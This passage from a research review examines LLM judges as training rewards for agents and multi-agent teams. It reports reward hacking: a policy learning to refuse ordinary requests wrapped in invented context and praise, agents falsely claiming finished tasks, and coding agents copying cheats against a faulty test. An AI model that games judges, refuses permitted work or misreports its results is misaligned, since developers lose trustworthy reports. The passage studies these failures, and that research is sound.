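When the judge could read the agent's statements, more than half of the attempts it passed had failed. Hiding the statements removed many of these false passes. Yang, Su and colleagues then queried the judge four times and rewarded an attempt only if all four verdicts were passes. This rule produced the best policy even though it rejected almost half of the successful attempts, which supports the earlier finding that false passes do more harm than false rejections.

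The vote also requires four times as many queries, and it removes only some of the errors. If every successful attempt had the same 62% chance of passing each query, only about 14% would pass all four, but 51% did, so the judge mostly repeated its verdicts. Voting filters out attempts that receive mixed verdicts, but it still accepts those that the judge wrongly passes every time.

The full ZeroGUI system raised the agent's success on all OSWorld tasks from 17.7% to 20.2%, but made it worse at recognising impossible tasks, where the right response is to report failure. Judging from the reported figures, its success on these fell from about 90% to 70%. Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that the judge wrongly passing failed attempts may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge had too little information about the software to tell which tasks were impossible.

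### Answers staged for the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more elaborate exploit. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning showed the familiar pattern of rising reward and falling gold score. When the judges reasoned first, the policies' gold scores kept rising, which looked like success.

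A policy built from Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround the refusals with invented context and praise that made them look correct. The researchers checked 100 of its outputs by hand and found this strategy in all of them. The policy's gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, probably when it learned the strategy.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on a creative-writing benchmark, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. So although a falling gold score is good evidence of over-optimisation, a rising one doesn't prove that the policy has improved, and someone still has to read the outputs.

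The small judges' accuracy on a fixed test also predicted little about the policies they trained. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, yet the two trained very different policies.

The agents in these experiments gave written answers. An agent could in principle stage evidence by arranging files or screens to satisfy a judge that inspects them, but none of these experiments tested how often training leads to this.

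### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads an answer before working out its own may accept it because it seems plausible. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics. A small Qwen model answered questions, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on the verdicts. The answer format left no room for written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

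The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers that pass can widen it. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was about 84%, and training produced a gap of only 9 points. So exploitation is a bigger danger on tasks the policy usually fails.

A panel of judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families rescore the answers and accepted only those that all three passed. The panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Training the policy directly against the panel didn't help either.

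Changing the order of the judge's work reduced false passes much more. When Zhou asked the judge to recompute the solution while checking, it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it passed 1.2%. The false-pass rate stayed at zero when this version of the judge supplied the training reward.

This defence requires a judge that can solve the task and answers that can be compared exactly. The judge passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can be fooled only on tasks it gets wrong, which were about 7% in this experiment. The defence would help much less with a research report, or with a problem that neither the policy nor the judge can solve.

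In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser that kept revising an agent found keywords that the judge rewarded. The accuracy of a code-quality judge plateaued despite several rounds of stricter definitions and added checks. Order mattered here too. When the judge wrote its reasons before its score, exact agreement with experts rose by 9.3 points, though it still matched them on only 28 of 54 code repositories.

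### Judges and rubrics that change during training

A policy trained with a fixed judge always optimizes for the same target. Yang, Guo and colleagues varied the target by randomly leaving out about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. The judge scored every attempt in a group on the same criteria, so GRPO could still compare the attempts.

The 50% version raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions. The method needs no extra judge calls and barely changed the reward on the training tasks. It slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

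Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of removing criteria at random. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, the chance that all three disappear is only one in eight. Removing similar criteria together raises that chance to one in two, and it improved the gold score further.

Another approach is to keep training the judge on the policy's latest attempts. Kimi K2's critic works this way, but Moonshot published no comparison with a frozen critic. In WebRL, a training method for web agents, the agents use earlier attempts to generate new tasks, according to *WEBSERV* (2025). New tasks can keep training challenging, but they don't by themselves correct a judge's mistakes.

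*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a fixed critic becomes outdated. One 7-billion-parameter model acts as both a search agent and its critic. The agent can ask for feedback partway through an attempt, and the critic suggests what to try next. The researchers update the critic after every 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They take two attempts at the same question, one successful and one failed, with similar histories before the request for feedback, and train the critic to prefer the advice from the successful attempt.

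The experiment ran for five rounds on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, with answers scored by how well they matched the answer key. Training only the critic raised the score from 67.7 to 71.3. Training only the agent raised it to 84.2 before it slipped to 83.6. Alternating between the two raised it to 86.6. In the last three rounds, each version of the agent did best with the critic from the same round, so the newest critic wasn't the best for every agent.

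But CAFE's critic gives advice, not rewards. The agent's reward comes from matching known answers, with small adjustments for asking for feedback, so the agent gains no reward by persuading the critic of something false. The experiment shows that feedback needs to adapt as the policy changes, but it doesn't show that updating a judge stops a policy from fooling it. CAFE also needs known answers to sort good advice from bad, and a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, to write the first examples.

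### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn an exploit by seeing a teammate use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so the experiments concern how agents behave in groups, not what reinforcement learning teaches them.

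Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the faulty test. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

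| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column is high for gpt-5.6-luna partly because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading the same statement, without having seen a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

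Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents learn what the system tolerates from the accept or reject label, but they also learn a working method from the code, which remains in the record after a rejection.

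Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent used the team chat to name the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the habit depended heavily on staying in the same conversation. Agents who stayed in the conversation where they had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

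If a team shares such a record while it trains, a single false pass could both reinforce the cheat through the update and lead teammates who see it accepted to produce more cheats for the judge to score. This is an inference from the two lines of research, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour. For shared records, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading.

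## Do judge rewards produce better agents?

A policy can exploit some of a judge's mistakes and still improve if the judge rewards enough real successes. Only training runs can show whether the policy improves, but most studies just measure how often the judge agrees with people.

### How accurate judges are on agents' work

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 rollouts by web agents running on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents worked on shopping sites, forums, live websites and business software. One of six experts labeled each rollout a success or a failure. A second expert also labeled a subset and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

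The table compares the benchmarks' own rules and several judges with the experts. *Precision* is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful attempts that the judge passed. The last four rows show newer judges, with figures from Wan and colleagues, who developed SeekJudge.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
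| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 42.4% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |

None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed had failed. The newer judges all exceed 70%, but most reject about half of the successful attempts. SeekJudge is the only one in the table with more than 70% precision and more than 75% recall. Wan and colleagues partly tuned its pass threshold on this benchmark, but this seems to have helped only slightly. When they scored each attempt with a version fitted on other attempts, its F1, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 76.6 to 75.9.

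The rules rejected 44% of the successes, sometimes for trivial reasons. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park would fail, because the rule accepted only the park's name by itself.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test with 27 models as judges. It collected 1,019 rollouts on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, each labeled by three people. On a subset of 284 hard cases, most of which the labelers disagreed on, the best judge scored below 70% and the average judge scored 52%. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent said the task was complete. They also relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

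Some of these attempts are hard for people to judge too. Wan and colleagues built a set of 278 attempts whose outcomes were unclear from the screenshots. An expert who judged them all once, without seeing the final labels, had an F1 of 82.2. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 reached 77.9, and SeekJudge-9B reached 74.2.

### Why false passes matter more than average agreement

Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed. With the precision and recall in the table, GPT-4o would pass about 25 of the successes and 11 of the failures. The rules would pass about 17 successes and 3 failures. Each would agree with the experts on about 84 of the 100 attempts. But 30% of the attempts that GPT-4o rewards would be failures, compared with 16% for the rules.

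If these errors were random, GPT-4o would be the better reward, because a larger gap between the pass rates for successes and failures would generally mean faster learning. GPT-4o would pass 83% of successes and 15% of failures, a gap of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the rules.

The judges' false passes followed a pattern, however. Lù and colleagues found that judges often accepted an agent's mistaken account of its own work. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to make false claims or to stop before completing a purchase.

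Training tends to reduce a judge's false rejections, but not its false acceptances. A policy that loses reward for naming a park in a full sentence can learn to reply with only the name, which is harmless. But if the judge rewards unfinished purchases, the policy has no reason to finish them.

A judge with 70% precision on a benchmark could have much lower precision early in training, when successes are rare and false passes therefore make up a larger share of the rewards.

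### Judges against rules in the same training runs

SeekJudge examines the recording of an attempt, not the live application. One 9-billion-parameter model plays four roles. For each step, one role describes what changed on the screen and another identifies what the agent clicked. Their notes form a text timeline. A third role reads the timeline and, if it needs more evidence, chooses a screenshot and asks a question about it. The fourth role answers from that screenshot alone. These questions and answers can continue for up to eight rounds before the verdict.

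Wan and colleagues chose this design because judges overlook details when they read many screenshots at once. They first gave a judge based on Qwen3-VL-8B only the screenshot that settled each case, then added others from the same attempt. The judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61 and its precision from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same length did not cause a similar drop.

SeekJudge also gives partial credit. It rates each attempt on several scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into one score. It sorts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. The reward is:

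reward = attempt score + 2 × average step score

To compare sources of reward, Wan and colleagues trained two policies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three kinds of OSWorld task: web browsing in Chrome, presentations in Impress, and operating-system tasks. Each kind had 12 to 24 training tasks and a similar number of test tasks. Every run used GRPO for 75 steps with eight attempts per task, and only the reward differed. They scored every policy, including those trained by judges, with OSWorld's rules.

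The table shows averages over the three kinds of task. Some of the training averages are calculated from the separate results.

| Source of reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, new tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
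| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

On new tasks, the policies trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with rules by an average of 3.3 points. Wan and colleagues give a standard error of 1.15 points for this gap. They repeated three of the runs and found a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 2.0 × √2, or 2.8 points, and the average of six such differences has a standard error of 2.8 ÷ √6, or 1.15 points. The gap is 2.9 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, although three repeated runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

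Most of SeekJudge's lead comes from UI-TARS, where it is 5.1 points, compared with 1.5 points for Qwen3-VL. The same calculation gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for each policy's average, so only the UI-TARS lead is well above the error. On Qwen3-VL's operating-system tasks, the rules produced the better policy, at 26.7% compared with 24.2% for SeekJudge.

The result also depends on which judge the developer uses. CUAJudge and OS-Themis did about as well as the rules when used to train UI-TARS, but about five points worse when used to train Qwen3-VL.

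It is less clear why SeekJudge beat the rules by the rules' own measure. The policies trained on rules did best on the training tasks but carried less of that success over to new ones. With so few training tasks, they may have learned habits that worked only on those tasks. Partial credit could help by separating failed attempts that a rule scores equally, but the evidence for this is mixed. For UI-TARS in Impress, success on new tasks was:

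- 30.4% with rules
- 35.9% with SeekJudge giving only pass or fail
- 33.6% with SeekJudge's attempt score
- 38.8% with the attempt score and step scores

SeekJudge was already ahead when it gave no partial credit, though some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The rules may also have been wrong on some tasks. In about 1,000 attempts on another benchmark, Codex disagreed with the rules on 71. A person who rechecked those 71 without knowing which verdicts were Codex's agreed with Codex on 48.

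However, SeekJudge's reward depended on OSWorld's rules, because Wan and colleagues used the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies to fit the statistical model behind the attempt score. When they replaced this model with one fitted without these attempts, UI-TARS reached 36.5% in Impress, still 6.1 points higher than with the rules. They checked this for only one policy and one kind of task.

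### Training where rules are unavailable

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on live websites, where pages change and most tasks have no program to check the result. GPT-4.1 judged each attempt from the task, the agent's final answer, its actions and recent screenshots. The agent earned a positive reward only if the judge passed the attempt and its output followed the required format.

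The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first imitated 412 successful attempts by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks. Its average success over three benchmarks rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after imitation and to 68.4% after reinforcement learning. The larger model scored 62.3%, so the judge's rewards appear to have helped the policy outperform the model it imitated.

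These benchmarks also use model judges to score answers. Some of the 16.4-point gain from reinforcement learning could therefore come from behaviour that raises scores from both the training judge and the benchmark judges without improving the answers. Having people check a sample of attempts would help show how much of the gain comes from this.

Yang and colleagues then replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained this model to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasons and verdicts on 12,500 rollouts, a process called *distillation*. The policy trained with the smaller judge averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4.1, but individual benchmarks differed more. It scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on popular websites, and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks.

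An untrained judge of the same size, Qwen3-VL-8B, did much worse. With this judge, the policy earned higher rewards in training but succeeded far less often when tested. Yang and colleagues identify this as reward hacking. A small judge can therefore supply a useful reward, but in this experiment it needed training first.

### A policy that ranks its own failures

In Wu and colleagues' method, *behavioural self-rewarding*, the judge has a smaller role. Tests decide whether an attempt at a software task passes, and the policy only ranks the failed attempts at the same task.

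Before the policy compares two attempts, the method removes the agent's written reasoning from both and shortens long outputs, but keeps the exact commands. This removes many of the claims that misled the judges in *AgentRewardBench*. The policy then picks the attempt that made more progress and marks its preference as slight, clear or strong.

A Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank competitors from paired contests, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that:

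probability that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j))

If two attempts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. An attempt that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The method ignores scores close to the group's average and scales the rest to produce the small added reward.

The table shows the success rate with tests alone and with the added rankings. SWE-bench-Live is a harder set of recent software issues.

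| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests alone | With rankings | SWE-bench-Live, tests alone | With rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The rankings helped in every case, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. The 14-billion-parameter policy also did better after 270 steps with rankings than after 400 steps without them. Wu and colleagues tested each policy three times, and its scores usually varied by about a point or less. These repeated tests don't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

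Ranking the successful attempts as well as the failed ones gave no further benefit, with a score of 33.1% after 270 steps. Ranking only the successful ones gave 32.0%. This fits the idea that a judge helps most when the tests provide no signal, such as when every attempt in a group fails.

The changes in behaviour were modest. The policy opened a relevant file before its first edit in 74.8% of attempts, up from 73.3%, and ran fewer searches.

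The judge had the correct patch when it compared attempts, but the policy did not have it while working. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recognise progress towards a known solution. Recognising progress on an unsolved task is harder, and a developer would have no reference patch to give the judge.

### Does offline accuracy predict training gains?

The results so far suggest that benchmark scores can help rule out a bad judge but don't reliably identify the best one. If they did, developers could save a lot of computing by using the scores to choose a judge.

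The SeekJudge experiment contains the clearest counterexample. OSWorld's rules were the test measure, so they agreed with it perfectly, yet they produced worse policies on new tasks than SeekJudge did. The other judges' ranking on the OmniGUIRewardBench benchmark was also a poor guide to how well their policies performed. CUAJudge had an F1 of 83.8 and OS-Themis 73.7, but the policies they trained averaged 24.8% and 24.1% on new tasks, a difference well within the noise.

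CUAJudge and OS-Themis failed in different ways during training. With Qwen3-VL as the policy, CUAJudge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points, while the success rate under OSWorld's rules rose by 5.1, so much of the apparent progress was probably over-optimisation. OS-Themis remained stricter than the rules throughout. With SeekJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 13.7 points and the success rate under the rules rose by 9.5.

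Benchmark accuracy can also measure the wrong skill for GRPO. Suppose a policy succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. A judge that passes every attempt at the easy task and fails every attempt at the hard one is 90% accurate. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

Two of SeekJudge's seven scales rate the task itself, including whether it is possible at all. These ratings may help on a benchmark that mixes different tasks, but they can't distinguish between attempts at the same task, so Wan and colleagues left them out of the training reward.

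How developers use the verdicts also matters. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the same judge but gave every step its own reward. Average success on new tasks fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and hardly changed for Qwen3-VL. A benchmark of the judge's accuracy could not have predicted that difference, because the judge was the same.

*OpenWebRL* offers some contrary evidence. On 500 rollouts that it had not trained on, the distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time, more often than any other judge in the comparison, and training with it produced an equally good policy. Those rollouts came from different stages of training, so they resembled the attempts the judge would have to score. A developer could make such a test more informative by having people label several attempts at each task, then checking whether the judge ranks them correctly.

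### The cost of judging

A typical *OpenWebRL* run made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 as a judge, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. The agent judge tested on DevAI cost about 19 cents per attempt. At that price, the same number of verdicts would cost about $8,000.

The main training run also took about 300 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. If an hour cost $5, that would be $1,500, so GPT-4.1's verdicts would add about a third to the computing bill. An agent judge at 19 cents per verdict would cost over five times as much as the training.

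Distillation moves most of this cost to the start. At 1.3 cents each, GPT-4.1's verdicts on the 12,500 rollouts would cost about $160, less than a third of the cost of judging one run. The developer must still pay to train and run the smaller judge, but can reuse it. But the judge may need new labels if a later policy behaves differently from the ones that produced those rollouts.

Sun and colleagues also used distillation to make judging cheaper. They found that the most reliable judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost too much for the millions of verdicts that large-scale training needs, so they trained two open judges, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 written judgments. These judges cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading models and came closest to them in accuracy on the hard cases.

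A developer can also distil an agent judge that works in several stages. The slow judge sorts a large set of outputs into grades, such as superior, average and bad. A faster model then learns to give each output a single number. One way to train it is to compare each output with all those in lower grades:

loss = −log(e^s ÷ (e^s + sum of e^s′ over the lower-graded outputs))

Here s is the output's score and s′ the score of each lower-graded output. If a superior output scores 2, an average one 1 and a bad one 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the superior output's score lowers the loss, so the model learns the order of the grades. This suits GRPO, which depends on how attempts compare. But the fast model only predicts the slow judge's verdict from the information it receives. If the slow judge had to open a file to find a mistake, a fast model that isn't given the file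 can only guess whether the mistake is there.

Judging takes time as well as money. If the judge starts only when an attempt ends, the processors that run the policy may sit idle until it finishes. SeekJudge instead writes its timeline while the desktop software carries out the agent's actions. This cut the extra time per interaction from 18.3 seconds to 7.9, and the total from 58.5 to 48.8.

Comparing every pair of attempts takes much more compute as groups grow, since eight attempts already make 28 pairs. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 20 comparisons by pairing attempts with similar records, as chess tournaments do with players.

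### Judging open-ended work

The agents in these experiments mostly worked on tasks with a fairly clear outcome, such as a changed setting, a purchase or a repaired program. Judges would be most useful for work that no program can check, but it is also hard to tell whether the judge is right about such work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

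The discussions and the confidence filter raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, and the remaining filters raised it to 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. That is only about two standard errors above chance, since the standard error for guessing on 92 pairs is about 5 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Almost all the models were within two standard errors of chance, and 92 pairs are too few to rank them with confidence.

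A judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time would reward the worse one 40% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. At the researchers' rate of 77%, the gap would be 54 points. A policy could still learn slowly from the smaller gap if the judge's errors were random. But Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for, and a policy could learn to exploit that.

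This tendency appeared when both proposals answered the same question, which is the comparison GRPO would need. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69%.

The test may underestimate what judges could do. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. A judge that could read earlier papers or run a small experiment might do better. The labels also only record which proposals researchers preferred, and someone would have to carry out the research to find out which would have led to useful results.

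## Does learned parallel work beat a single agent?

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than one agent, and extra tokens often improve results without teamwork. Sceptics therefore suspect that developers credit teams with gains that come from extra compute. They also argue that dividing a task loses information, because each agent sees only part of the work and passes on only a summary of it.

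Anthropic, which runs such a team, provides some of the best support for the first argument. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and hands parts of it to sub-agents. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the team beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test. But on average, Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On the web research questions in BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens.

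Anthropic directed this team with prompts and doesn't mention training it to coordinate. Early versions created 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so the engineers added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison. Results therefore show a benefit from training only if the trained orchestrator beats a well-prompted one.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the argument about lost information in mathematical form. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that pass between the agents in a team. If the agents write M using only C, then:

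I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality means that a summary can't hold more information about the answer than the text it summarises. If a sub-agent reads one bank's statements and omits a footnoted exception from its report, the orchestrator can't recover that exception from the report.

The comparison assumes a single agent that uses its whole context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a real agent uses its context badly. It also assumes that C contains everything the team saw. But thirty sub-agents reading 100,000 tokens each would read 3 million in total, while K2.5's context holds about 256,000. A single agent would also have to discard or summarise most of that material, so both approaches lose information on very wide tasks.

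A team's lead over a single agent can come from having sub-agents at all, from training the orchestrator, or from using more compute. Few experiments separate these effects.

### Kimi K2.5 with and without sub-agents

Moonshot tested K2.5 alone and as the orchestrator of a team of sub-agents, which Moonshot calls a swarm. WideSearch requires tables of facts, and its score, item F1, measures how well the individual entries match the correct ones. Swarm Bench is Moonshot's own test.

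| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

The swarm was also faster on WideSearch, where the single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long to reach the same score. The gap widened as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. Over that range, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 units to more than 7. The swarm's grew from about 0.6 to 1.6, although *Kimi K2.5* describes it as nearly constant.

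The BrowseComp gain shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the single agent can clear its context. In the 60.6% result, Moonshot counted a task as failed if the agent ran out of context. With a method called discard-all, which let the agent delete its history and carry on, it scored 74.9%. About four-fifths of the swarm's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with an agent that couldn't clear its context.

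The remaining 3.5-point gap may be real. Moonshot ran BrowseComp once per configuration. If it used all 1,266 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 1.7 points, so the gap is roughly two standard errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger single model, also came close to the swarm, with a score of 77.9%.

The other two benchmarks lack this check. Moonshot's evaluation settings list no context management for WideSearch, so some of the single agent's failures there may also come from overflowing its context. Swarm Bench favours the swarm by design, because its tasks include reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words, which one agent would struggle to fit into its context. A gain there supports using sub-agents for very large jobs, but it can't show how often ordinary work needs them.

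None of these comparisons holds compute equal. Moonshot's appendix lists step limits for each agent but none for the whole team. The orchestrator could take 100 steps on both WideSearch and Swarm Bench, while each sub-agent could take 100 on WideSearch and 50 on Swarm Bench. On BrowseComp, the limits were 15 for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent, so an orchestrator that launched 20 sub-agents once could use up to 2,015 steps in total. At most 115 of those would be critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps and only the longest branch of parallel work. Moonshot's chart comparing the swarm with discard-all uses critical steps, so it shows less waiting time but not less total work.

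Larger teams tend to use more tokens in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use on application development tasks as the number of agents grew. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising. The developer's bill can therefore go up even when each agent uses fewer tokens.

Moonshot's scores also can't show what PARL added, because there is no untrained orchestrator for comparison. Speed alone is weak evidence that training helped, because parallel agents can save time without it. Anthropic reports that running sub-agents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, using prompts to coordinate the agents.

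### Teams and single agents with equal limits

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams that had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons. The agents had no tools and answered questions that required combining several facts. Prompts set out how each team should work. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two question sets for the single agent and three of the five team designs.

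| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent beat every team. At 10,000, it led the debating agents by only 0.6 points, but still led the team that worked on subtasks in parallel, the design most like a swarm, by 2.7. The teams did better at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reason at all. The limit doesn't cover final answers, so the teams may have done some extra reasoning in the answers that agents passed to one another.

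The single agent also used fewer thinking tokens. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 thinking tokens per question when working alone and about 530 as a sequential team. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. Tran and Kiela found that the team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes uncovered the answer, but more often the team drifted away from the question.

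In the same table, raising the single agent's limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens added only 0.8 points. This limits the sceptics' argument about compute, because extra compute can't explain a team's gain if a single agent can't benefit from it. On these questions, though, the teams didn't gain much more from extra compute than the single agent did.

Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see when a team would help. Qwen3-30B did better alone when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team did clearly better when they replaced 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to the clutter an agent collects while searching, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The experiment supports the idea that teams can help when an agent can't use its context well, although the damage had to be severe.

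Tools could change the result, since sub-agents that search can bring in new information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents with tools on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total limit on iterations, so each team member got fewer. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score. On Finance Agent, for example, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 80.8%.

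| Benchmark | Single agent | Change with an orchestrator | Change with the best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
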